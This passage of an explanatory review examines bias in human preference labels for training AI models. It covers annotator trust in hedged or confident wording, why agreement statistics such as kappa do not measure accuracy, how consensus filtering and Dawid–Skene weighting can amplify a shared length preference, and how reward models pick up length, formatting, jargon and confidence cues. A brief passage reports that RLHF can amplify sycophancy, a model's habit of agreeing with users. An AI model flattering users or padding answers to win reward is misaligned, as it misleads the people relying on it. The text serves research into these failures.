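Whether confident wording is a sign of a correct answer depends on the model that wrote it. Rathi and colleagues asked three models released in 2024 to answer exam questions and express their certainty. OpenAI's GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strengtheners, which are words that express high certainty. Two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether their wording was strong or weak, so the tone of their answers wouldn't help an annotator tell which was right. In newer models, wording may track accuracy better or worse. An annotator who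 doesn't know how accurate a model is can't tell how far to trust its confident wording.

People can learn when to rely on a model's answers if someone shows them its mistakes. In a longer version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues told participants after each of 50 rounds whether they had made the right decision. For one group, the model's confident answers were always correct and its hedged ones always wrong. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

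A second group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. During those rounds they relied on 81% of the confident answers, although only 66% were correct. The first group had relied on 94% in its early rounds, so seeing the errors did reduce people's trust, but it remained higher than the answers' accuracy justified. The effect also lasted through the remaining 30 rounds. Marvin's wording perfectly indicated whether its answers were correct in those rounds, yet this group made the right decision in only 86% of them, compared with 98% for a third group that had instead seen five correct answers with hedges. Most annotators who compare answers get no such feedback, because most prompts have no answer key.

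Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) found in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that hedges can also help people make better judgements. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI system tries to pick it out, but the person can't see which piece it picked. The 210 participants read part of the conversation and decided whether to accept the AI's move or intervene, for example by asking it to explain. Different groups saw different versions of the AI's messages.

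| What the AI's message contained | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Added description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell correct moves from wrong ones. A description of the piece gave them something to check, and they accepted fewer wrong moves. Hedges helped further when the researchers used the known answers to add them only to messages about wrong moves. Messages with and without hedges differed in length by only about two words on average, so length is unlikely to explain the improvement.

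The last row shows the results for less accurate hedges. Poelitz and colleagues added a hedge whenever the model's own estimate of which piece was right was too uncertain. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Participants accepted those 13 correct moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves had a description but no hedge. That comparison is based on few moves, and accepting a move is different from choosing between two answers. But an annotator who reacts the same way could choose a plainly stated wrong answer over a correct one with an unnecessary hedge.

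## Why agreement statistics do not show a shared bias

A shared preference for length can raise agreement while lowering accuracy, as the earlier comparison of two kinds of annotator showed. This can happen because agreement statistics measure how often annotators make the same choices, not whether those choices are correct. Some common ways of cleaning labels also make the bias worse.

### What the formulas compare

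Raw agreement, $P_o$, is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can be high by luck. Two people who toss coins match half the time, and two people who mark almost everything "no" match almost always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. If the two annotators choose the first answer in shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the pairs, then $P_e = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

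*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) compares kappa with its main alternatives. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on a rating scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, which matters when one label is much more common than the others.

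Agreement statistics can differ widely on the same labels because they estimate chance agreement differently. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of wording in news articles that can bias readers, two annotators looked for appeals to the bandwagon effect in 50 articles and agreed on 45. But one had marked only three articles and the other four, so chance agreement was 0.87 and kappa only 0.23. AC1 would be nearly 0.9 on the same data, because its estimate of chance agreement falls when one label dominates, while kappa's rises. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports a similar gap, with a kappa of 0.25 and an AC1 of 0.88 for a two-way label on which all three annotators agreed 84% of the time.

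The choice of statistic can decide whether a dataset looks reliable, but raw agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 don't compare labels with the correct answers. If two annotators reversed all their binary choices, they would still agree on the same items. All four statistics would stay the same, even if each annotator's accuracy fell from 90% to 10%.

Agreement does set some limits on accuracy. If every pair has exactly one better answer, then whenever two annotators disagree, one of them is right. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Their average accuracy must therefore lie between

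$$\frac{1-P_o}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+P_o}{2}$$

If two annotators agree on 60% of comparisons, their average accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. At 90% agreement, it can be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Higher agreement widens the range of possible accuracy in both directions.

People have long confused agreement with accuracy. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) point to a 1997 manual for labelling dialogue that describes kappa as a way to "assess labelling accuracy".

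### Two careful annotators and two who follow length

Agreement statistics can be misleading because careful annotators can have a low kappa. Suppose the two answers in each pair appear in random order, and the longer one is better in half the pairs. Two careful annotators ignore length and each pick the better answer 75% of the time. Their errors are independent, so they are both right in 56.25% of pairs (0.75 × 0.75) and both wrong in 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25). They therefore agree 62.5% of the time. Each chooses the first answer in half the pairs, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.25.

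Two other annotators each pick the longer answer 95% of the time, regardless of its content. The same arithmetic gives an agreement of 90.5% and a kappa of 0.81. They are right on 95% of aligned pairs, where the longer answer is better, but on only 5% of conflict pairs, where it is worse.

| Annotators | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful annotators | 62.5% | 0.25 | 75% |
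| Two length-followers | 90.5% | 0.81 | 50% |

Alpha and AC1 would be nearly equal to kappa here because both labels are equally common. Self-consistency would match the agreement column if annotators judged each repeated item afresh instead of remembering their first choice. A common rule of thumb accepts values of 0.8 or more and treats values below 0.67 as suspect. A project that followed this rule would keep the two annotators who do no better than a coin flip.

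To see why this happens, let $p$ be the probability that an annotator picks a particular answer in a pair. Two such annotators agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Agreement depends only on how far $p$, the probability that an annotator picks a given text, is from one half. The difference is squared, so its direction doesn't matter. Knowledge of the subject and a shared habit of picking the longer text both move $p$ away from one half, so both raise agreement.

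Real annotators favor length much less than the length-followers in this example. In the datasets described earlier, people chose the longer answer in roughly 54% to 60% of pairs. Following length also gives more accurate labels when longer answers are usually better. The length-followers would match the careful pair's 75% accuracy if the longer answer were better in about 78% of pairs. The example shows that annotators can agree often and still produce poor labels, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

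A whole pool of annotators can acquire the same bias in ordinary ways. James notes that biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons".

### Biases that only some annotators have

Agreement statistics are better at exposing a bias that differs between annotators than one they share. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the same machine-written texts, and their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The second person was evidently far more generous than the others. Pearson correlation ignores such offsets, and the correlations between their ratings were about 0.17. Alpha penalises offsets and was 0.014, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. If all three had been equally generous, that penalty would have disappeared, but the ratings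 would have been no more accurate.

In a similar case from the news benchmark, one annotator found wording that plays on negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, which suggests that they used different thresholds. A manager who sees those counts can discuss the threshold with both annotators. If both had used the same wrong threshold, the manager would have seen no discrepancy to ask about.

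Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, studied what such patterns do to a model trained on the labels. They simulated a dataset of 3,000 items so that they would know the true labels. Each item had one feature and one of five labels, and they varied how strongly the feature predicted the label. They then added annotator errors, in 200 versions with kappa ranging from 0 to 1, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the remaining 1,000 against both the annotators' labels and the true ones.

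When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the annotators' labels, so the usual test, which uses the annotators' labels, understated its accuracy. Random errors have no pattern, so the network mostly did not learn them, even when kappa was very low.

Reidsma and Carletta then made the simulated annotators overuse the least common label, and the network learned to overuse it too. The network could then score higher against the annotators' labels than against the true ones, because repeating the annotators' mistake counted as correct. This false improvement appeared below a kappa of about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly, but it could appear even above 0.8 when the feature predicted the label only weakly. No kappa threshold is safe, because the same kappa can occur with harmless or harmful errors.

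The simulation is a fairly mild version of the problem. Overusing a label lowered kappa, so a very strong bias would at least have looked suspicious, whereas a shared length preference can raise kappa.

Reidsma and Carletta also proposed a check that tests whether two annotators' labels are related on the items where they disagree. If the disagreements are random, there should be no relation. This can work with five labels but not with a choice between two answers, because whenever two annotators disagree, one must have chosen the first answer and the other the second. Reidsma and Carletta warned that the check would miss some patterns. A bias that both annotators share mostly affects the items on which they agree, which the check leaves out.

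### What happens when a project keeps only unanimous labels

Discarding contested labels can remove a larger share of conflict pairs, where the better response is shorter, than of aligned pairs, where it is longer. Suppose three annotators with a moderate length preference judge independently, and each is right on 90% of aligned pairs and 60% of conflict pairs. All three are right on 72.9% of aligned pairs and all wrong on 0.1%. On conflict pairs, the figures are 21.6% and 6.4%. A project that keeps only unanimous labels therefore keeps 73% of the aligned pairs but 28% of the conflict pairs.

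The table shows the result and a second case in which the preference is strong enough to reduce accuracy on conflict pairs to 30%. Both cases are illustrative.

| | Moderate bias, one annotator | Moderate bias, unanimous labels | Strong bias, one annotator | Strong bias, unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 75% | 94% | 60% | 69% |
| Accuracy, conflict pairs | 60% | 77% | 30% | 7% |
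| Labels that favour the longer answer | 65% | 79% | 80% | 97% |
| Conflict pairs, share of the data | 50% | 28% | 50% | 34% |

With a moderate bias, the filter removes many errors and improves accuracy even on conflict pairs, but it also removes most of those pairs. The longer answer is actually better in 72% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% before filtering. A reward model could learn to favour length from the remaining labels even if all of them were correct.

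When the bias is strong, annotators are usually wrong on conflict pairs, so the filter mostly discards the cases where someone noticed the better answer. About 93% of the conflict labels it keeps are wrong. Overall accuracy still rises from 60% to 69% because so many of the remaining pairs are aligned, and a manager who looked only at that figure would conclude that the filter had worked.

Which case is more realistic depends on the task. OpenAI's annotators preferred edited summaries about three quarters of the time even when the edit was shorter, which is closer to the moderate case, but they could check each summary against its source.

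### Why more votes don't help

Majority voting reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If five annotators are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time.

The annotators with the strong bias are also right 60% of the time, but their errors cluster on conflict pairs. If one of them gets a pair wrong, the probability that another does too rises from 40% to about 63%. A majority vote of five is right on 99% of aligned pairs and 16% of conflict pairs, or 58% overall, which is slightly worse than one annotator. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches 50%, because the vote is almost always right on aligned pairs and almost always wrong on conflict pairs.

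A more sophisticated method gives better annotators more weight. Dawid and Skene published the standard version in 1979. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, without an answer key. For one item, the probability of the labels that annotators gave is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_M) = \sum_t \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here $t$ runs over the possible true labels, $\pi_t$ is how common label $t$ is, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives the label $y_j$ when the true label is $t$. The calculation can start from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's error rates against that guess, then uses those rates to make a better guess, giving more weight to the annotators who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

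The formula multiplies the annotators' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Annotators who rely on a shared cue, such as length, violate this assumption because the same long, wrong answer misleads all of them.

Suppose a pool contains three of the earlier length-followers and the two careful annotators. The majority vote usually goes to the longer answer, so the method's first estimate of the correct labels mostly records which answer was longer. The method then gives more weight to the length-followers, who match this estimate closely, and less to the careful annotators, who appear to choose at random. With enough data, it would estimate that the length-followers are right about 95% of the time and the careful annotators about 50%, when their real accuracies are 50% and 75%. These estimates fit the data well because length explains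 the pattern of agreement better than quality does, and the labels alone don't show that the method is tracking length instead of quality.

### Does a recent consensus method have this problem?

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) uses Dawid–Skene estimation to prepare preference data. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), infers a preferred answer for each pair, discards the pairs it classes as ties, and gives the rest more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. The estimation step uses the product formula above, so it also assumes that annotators' errors are independent.

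Huang and colleagues' table of probabilities $C^{(j)}$ can represent some systematic errors, such as an annotator calling too many pairs a tie. But its labels refer to the first answer, the second answer or a tie. A length preference favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, so it looks like scattered mistakes in this table. The *reliability score* is the average of an annotator's estimated chances of giving the right label. Since the method infers the right labels from the annotations, the score measures how well an annotator fits the inferred consensus. It averaged 0.646 in MultiPref, one of the two datasets they used.

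The weighting step could also favour aligned pairs, though less than a strict filter does. With the default setting, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a two-to-one vote by equally reliable annotators gets 0.54, and an even split gets 0.50. For the three annotators with the moderate length preference, aligned pairs would get about 24% more weight on average than conflict pairs, assuming the method infers the majority's choice. Labels favouring the longer answer would make up 69% of the total weight, compared with 66% under an unweighted majority vote and 79% if the project kept only unanimous labels.

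Discarding ties could add to the effect. Plain averaging classed 12% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, while RGPO classed 29%. In HelpSteer2, the other dataset, the share rose from 12% to 32%. If annotators disagree more on conflict pairs, RGPO probably removes a larger share of these pairs than of others. Huang and colleagues don't report the lengths of the answers in the discarded pairs, which could show whether this happens.

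In one of their examples, all four annotators preferred the same explanation of the Sierpinski triangle, a repeating geometric pattern. The preferred explanation sets out the construction more clearly, in numbered steps, but it is also about 25 words longer than the other. Someone who checked the geometry and someone who liked longer answers would both choose it, so the unanimous vote doesn't show which kind of annotator labelled the pair.

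The results for the trained models are more reassuring. Huang and colleagues compared models trained with and without RGPO in 12 set-ups, which combined two base models, two datasets and three training methods. They measured how often each model's answers beat a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark that also reports a win rate adjusted for length. The adjusted rate was higher with RGPO in all 12 set-ups, though the gain was under one point in three, and the smallest was 0.06 points. If RGPO had mainly taught the models to write more, the adjusted rates should not have improved so consistently.

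When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on MultiPref with the SimPO method, RGPO raised the unadjusted win rate from 69% to 85% and the adjusted one from 73% to 80%. The unadjusted rate had been lower than the adjusted one and was now higher. That would make sense if the new model wrote longer answers and won some comparisons because of their length, although there was clearly a real improvement too.

So RGPO shares the weakness of Dawid–Skene in principle, but these experiments don't show that it caused much harm. They also don't test the inferred labels against known answers. A win rate can go up because the method removed careless errors, even if it left a shared bias in place. HelpSteer2 also has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the record instead. One "annotator" in their estimates may therefore be several people.

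### What agreement is still good for

Agreement statistics are still useful. An annotator who clicks at random on a two-way choice agrees with the others about half the time and has a kappa near zero. Annotators who understand an instruction differently also disagree, often on the same kinds of item. Low agreement therefore gives a developer a good reason to check the annotators and the instructions, and it can be calculated without an answer key.

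There is also some direct evidence that annotators who agree with each other read more carefully. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two answers before choosing between them. Annotators who agreed reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the answers more often. The paper interprets rereading as deliberate review and the back-and-forth as indecision. A careful reader can still prefer longer answers, so this is better evidence that agreement reflects attention than that it reflects accuracy.

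Annotators also disagree for reasons other than bad work. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It distinguishes four causes of disagreement: annotators who don't follow the instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, items that don't contain enough information, and questions that depend on personal values. Retraining annotators helps only with the first. The paper cites research on managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting the work and refusing to pay for it, even though the task was probably unclear.

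Agreement also drops when the answers are close in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed much more when they compared three systems of clearly different quality than when they compared six systems, several of which were similar. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this. Under the model, two unbiased annotators agree about 91% of the time when one answer is three points better, but only 53% of the time when it is half a point better, even though their skill and effort are unchanged.

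Low agreement can even accompany labels that match expert judgement. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine language models as a standard for evaluating AI judges. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and conciseness, and alpha averaged only 0.28. But when a more experienced team rated a random sample of 210 answers, 91% of the original annotators' ratings counted as accurate.

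The skewed data that made kappa so low in the news benchmark is part of the explanation. Most answers were good, so most ratings were high. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but chance agreement was also high. The results for two of the six qualities show this pattern.

| Quality | Alpha | All three annotators agreed | Accuracy against experts | Correlation with experts |
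|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 68% | 84% | 0.56 |
| Conciseness | 0.15 | 88% | 95% | 0.12 |

Alpha was lower for conciseness, yet accuracy was higher. The accuracy measure was lenient, though, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues counted a rating as accurate if it fell anywhere between the lowest and highest of three expert ratings. An annotator who gave every answer a high mark would often pass. The correlation with the experts' ratings averaged only 0.33 over all six qualities and was 0.12 for conciseness. The ratings were rarely far from the experts' view, but they did not separate better answers from worse ones very well. The study is good evidence that a low alpha doesn't prove labels wrong, but weaker evidence that these particular labels were right.

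### The missing check: discriminant validity

A developer who suspects that annotators prefer longer responses needs to know whether the labels follow length more closely than they should. This is a question of *discriminant validity*, which a measure has if its results are not too strongly related to something it isn't supposed to measure. A reading test lacks discriminant validity if its scores mostly reflect children's eyesight.

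Harvey and colleagues describe one test for a shared bias, in which a developer trains a model to predict information from the annotations that the annotations shouldn't contain. They cite a study of language-understanding benchmarks in which a model could identify which annotator had written an example. For preference labels, a developer could try to predict each choice from only the lengths of the two answers. In the illustrative example, these predictions would be correct 95% of the time for the length-followers and no more often than chance for the careful annotators.

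Kappa can also reveal this bias if the developer records each choice as "the longer answer" or "the shorter answer" instead of "the first" or "the second". The length-followers each choose the longer answer 95% of the time, so their expected chance agreement rises to 90.5%. This equals their actual agreement, so their kappa falls from 0.81 to 0, while the careful annotators' kappa stays at 0.25. The choices are the same, but the new labels include information about length that the usual calculation leaves out.

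Even this doesn't prove bias without an independent measure of quality. If the longer answer were better in 80% of pairs, the careful annotators would choose it 65% of the time without considering length, and their kappa under the new coding would fall to about 0.18.

None of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed reported testing discriminant validity. Several knew that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, but felt they needed it for others to accept their data. One described a gap between what reviewers consider good enough and what the field ought to be doing. The interviewees all worked in North America and mostly labelled text for law, education or general machine learning, so AI companies may have different habits, and may run such tests without publishing them.

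*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) is rare in reporting both agreement and a test for length bias for the same annotators. Three annotators judged 500 pairs of stories, each with one story by a newly trained model and one by the model it was based on. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.548. The researchers also compared the new model's win rates for its longer and shorter stories and found no significant difference ($z = -1.01$). Annotators can therefore agree moderately without showing an obvious length preference.

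But that test can't rule out a bias. It has no independent measure of quality, so a preference for length could have gone unnoticed if the longer stories were slightly worse. Stories also have no answer key, so the comparison couldn't include accuracy. Hosking and colleagues did compare annotators with a separate set of labels in their study of assertive wording, but they reported agreement only for an earlier experiment. No published study seems to measure agreement, a preference for a cue and accuracy on known answers in the same pool of human annotators. Without one, it is unclear how often high agreement in real preference data comes from a shared bias.

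## How the bias enters the reward model and the trained system

A reward model learns whatever predicts the annotators' choices, so it learns a shared preference for length or confidence along with their judgement of quality. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, so a modest preference among annotators can lead the model to write long or confident answers almost every time. But reward models can also have biases that are stronger than the annotators' or opposite to them, so a biased reward model does not prove that the annotators are equally biased.

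### Why more labels don't remove a shared preference

Suppose many annotators judge the same pair of answers. Let $p$ be the share who choose A, and let $d = r_A - r_B$ be the difference between the scores that the reward model gives. The average training penalty is

$$L(d) = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d))$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - p$, which is zero only where $\sigma(d) = p$. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model's predicted probability matches the share of annotators who chose A. The earlier model of an annotator who uses cues gives that share as a logistic function of three differences, so the best-fitting scores satisfy

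$$r_A - r_B = b_q \cdot \Delta\text{quality} + b_l \cdot \Delta\text{length} + b_c \cdot \Delta\text{confidence}$$

The annotators' cue weights appear in the reward at full size. Extra labels make the estimate of $b_l$ more precise, but they don't move it towards zero. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, under a similar idealisation in which the reward model has infinite data. It concludes that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves, not from a failure to model them.

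When one answer is better by one point of quality but the other is 300 words longer, annotators with a quality weight $b_q$ of 1 and a length weight of 0.5 per hundred words give the better answer a lead of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so they choose it about 38% of the time. With a hundred labels, the estimate of this lead would have a standard error of about 0.2. Ten thousand labels would reduce the error to about 0.02, and the reward model would then almost certainly rank the worse answer higher. With these weights and a one-point quality gap, the worse answer scores higher whenever it is more than 200 words longer.

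Random error has a different effect. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels get flipped by accident, whatever the answers contain. The share of annotators who appear to choose A becomes

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If fewer than half the labels flip, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so the score difference keeps its sign, though it shrinks. The table shows this for the same pair.

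| Annotators | Labels for the better answer | Fitted lead of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| No length preference | 73% | +1.00 |
| No length preference, 20% of labels flipped | 64% | +0.57 |
| Half prefer long answers, half prefer short ones | 65% | +0.62 |
| All prefer long answers | 38% | −0.50 |
| All prefer long answers, 20% of labels flipped | 43% | −0.30 |

In the third row, half the annotators have a length weight of 0.5 and half have −0.5. These preferences are just as strong as those in the fourth row, but they mostly cancel out. So the main danger is a length preference that annotators share, which also raises their agreement.

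Random error also does some harm. In a small dataset it can reverse a close pair by chance, and it shrinks large leads proportionally more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, a three-point lead shrinks to about 1.2 points, while a one-point lead shrinks to about 0.6. Collecting more labels can reduce the chance reversals, but more labels from the same annotators would not fix the problems in the last two rows.

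### Reward models compared with people

This derivation assumes that the reward model can measure quality as well as the annotators can. Real reward models often can't, so researchers have to test the models' biases directly.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people on five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used a language model to rewrite answers into counterfactual pairs, in which one version exaggerated the feature and the rest stayed as similar as possible. They then checked which version four open reward models scored higher.

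Three people also judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority judgment counted. For four features, the judges were online workers with approval ratings of at least 99%. Judging the vagueness pairs required knowledge of language research, so three of the researchers did it themselves. They knew the hypothesis, which makes the human result for vagueness less independent than the others.

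The researchers measured how strongly choices correlated with each feature, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (−0.12), while the reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

The averages hide large differences between features. For structure, the reward models chose the list-like version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The largest disagreements were over jargon and vagueness, where the models differed from the human majority on more than half of the pairs. People chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models.

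The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. This is consistent with the earlier studies in which people modestly preferred longer answers, because the extra words here were mostly padding. The rewriting model was instructed to make an answer longer and change nothing else.

The human figure for length is also rather uncertain. Ties and split votes left only 89 usable pairs, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement score for length was the lowest of the five, and implies that all three people agreed on only about one pair in six. The gap between 33.7% and 60.1% is still too large to dismiss as noise.

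The four reward models had all learned from the same public collection of preference data, called Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs to see whether the labels contained the same biases. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. (The researchers treat these labels as human choices, but the collection combines several datasets, and some labels may not come from people.)

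The labels were only slightly biased towards jargon, and other people who saw jargon in isolation disliked it. A developer who found that the reward model scored jargon more highly and blamed the annotators would probably overestimate their bias.

### How a weak pattern becomes a strong one

Part of the exaggeration comes from turning scores into choices, which can make a reward model look much more biased than the labels even when it has copied them perfectly. Suppose two answers are equally good, and annotators give the longer one a lead of 0.2 points, which means they choose it 55% of the time. A reward model that had learned exactly this preference would score the longer answer higher in every such pair, so it would appear to choose the longer answer 100% of the time.

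Turning scores into choices can't explain the whole result for length. It makes a weak preference look strong, but it doesn't reverse a preference, and people mostly rejected the longer version.

A reward model can also use length as a substitute for quality that it can't measure. Suppose annotators give length no weight, but answers in the training data are 0.3 points better for every extra hundred words. A network that can detect length but can't check facts may learn a length weight of up to about 0.3, because length predicts the labels. It will then apply that weight to padded answers, where the extra words add nothing.

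The Skywork training data suggests that even this isn't the full explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length correlated with the labels about as strongly in the training sample as in the human judgements of the rewritten pairs. The labels in the sample therefore don't seem to reward length by themselves. The models may have learned the preference from features that often accompany length, or from text used to train them before preference training. The study doesn't separate these possibilities.

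In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how little biased data is needed to change a reward model. They started from about 72,000 pairs with labels based on GPT-4's ratings and removed every pair that contained bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. They measured the effect on 200 new pairs whose answers differed only in formatting.

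| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold text | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to at most about 500 pairs. The experiment's design helps explain how so few labels could have such a large effect. The researchers had removed all other examples with the formatting, so the added pairs were the model's only training examples with bold text or lists, and in all of them the formatted answer won. An ordinary dataset would also contain pairs in which the plain answer won, which would push the model in the other direction.

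A length bias would be harder to inject this way, because almost every pair differs in length and so carries some evidence about it. Hedges are closer to the formatting case because they are rare in the preference datasets described earlier, so a few hundred consistent labels could plausibly determine how a reward model treats them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Newer reward models can penalise length

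Developers have known about length bias for years and now select training data to reduce it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this has worked by comparing four recent reward models with an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a smaller network.

The test used school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. For each problem, the researchers had a language model write an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct solution of similar length (171 words) and a longer version of the correct solution (477 words). They then measured how often the reward model scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. If its scores depended only on correctness, this should happen equally often for the short and long versions.

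| Reward model | Correct solution is short | Correct solution is long | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The older model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar. It looked accurate in the second column only because the correct solution was also longer, as in an aligned pair. A developer who tested it only on such pairs would have thought it better than every newer model.

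All four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was long. Fein and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove the preference for length had overcorrected. A reward model can reasonably score a correct solution somewhat lower for padding, but it shouldn't score a wrong solution higher for being shorter.

The same models don't penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a broad test set for reward models, the Skywork Llama model still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model. These figures don't control for quality, so some of the correlation may arise because the longer answers were better. In another test, the researchers generated 64 answers to each general prompt and compared their lengths with their scores. The absolute correlation within a prompt averaged only about 0.10 across the five models.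 That is good evidence that length no longer dominates these models' scores, although it still distorts some comparisons.

These results also limit what we can infer about annotators from a reward model. The newer models score long solutions lower, but this doesn't show that annotators dislike them, because developers had deliberately changed the data. Similarly, a reward model with no length bias wouldn't show that its annotators had none.

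### Hedges and stated confidence

Reward models have improved less in how they treat uncertainty. Fein and colleagues took answers to multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. A sensible reward model should score unhedged correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and unhedged wrong answers.

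When the correct answer contained the hedge and the wrong answer didn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, the five reward models chose the hedged correct answer over the unhedged wrong one only 25% to 47% of the time. Accuracy fell by 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four newer models and by 9.4 points for the older one, which was poor at recognising correct answers even without the hedge.

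When both answers were wrong, the four newer models scored the hedged one higher on less than 6% of the mathematics questions. That figure alone could exaggerate the bias, since even a tiny penalty for hedging would make a reward model score the plain answer higher every time. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence because, to cause it, the penalty for hedging had to outweigh the difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one, and it often did.

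The penalty wasn't universal. On one of the four benchmarks, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, the Allen AI model preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. The researchers tested only one hedge, in short answers to questions with a single correct option. A reward model might respond differently to a doctor's careful qualification in a longer answer.

The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested also penalised hedges much more than annotators did, so this pattern is not new and has persisted despite newer training data.

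In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested an even simpler cue. They took good and bad answers from a benchmark and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each, with an instruction explaining the 0-to-10 scale. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently preferred the high-score version of an otherwise identical answer, even when the answer was bad. When the researchers gave the good answer a low score and the bad answer a high one, the models chose the bad answer much more often than before.

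This preference is one of the clearest cases of a reward model bias that annotators probably didn't teach directly. As Leng and colleagues point out, preference datasets generally contain no such confidence scores, so annotators had few chances to reward them. The models must have generalised from something else, perhaps confident wording or what they had learned about the word "confidence" in ordinary text.

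Fein and colleagues later ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", checking whether a reward model preferred the "high" label more often on questions it could answer correctly. The correlation ranged from almost zero for the older model to 0.35 for the best of the newer ones, so some recent reward models link stated confidence to correctness, but only loosely.

### From scores to behaviour

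Reinforcement learning raises the language model's score but penalises it for moving away from the original model. If $\beta$ is the size of that penalty and $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$, the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \cdot e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

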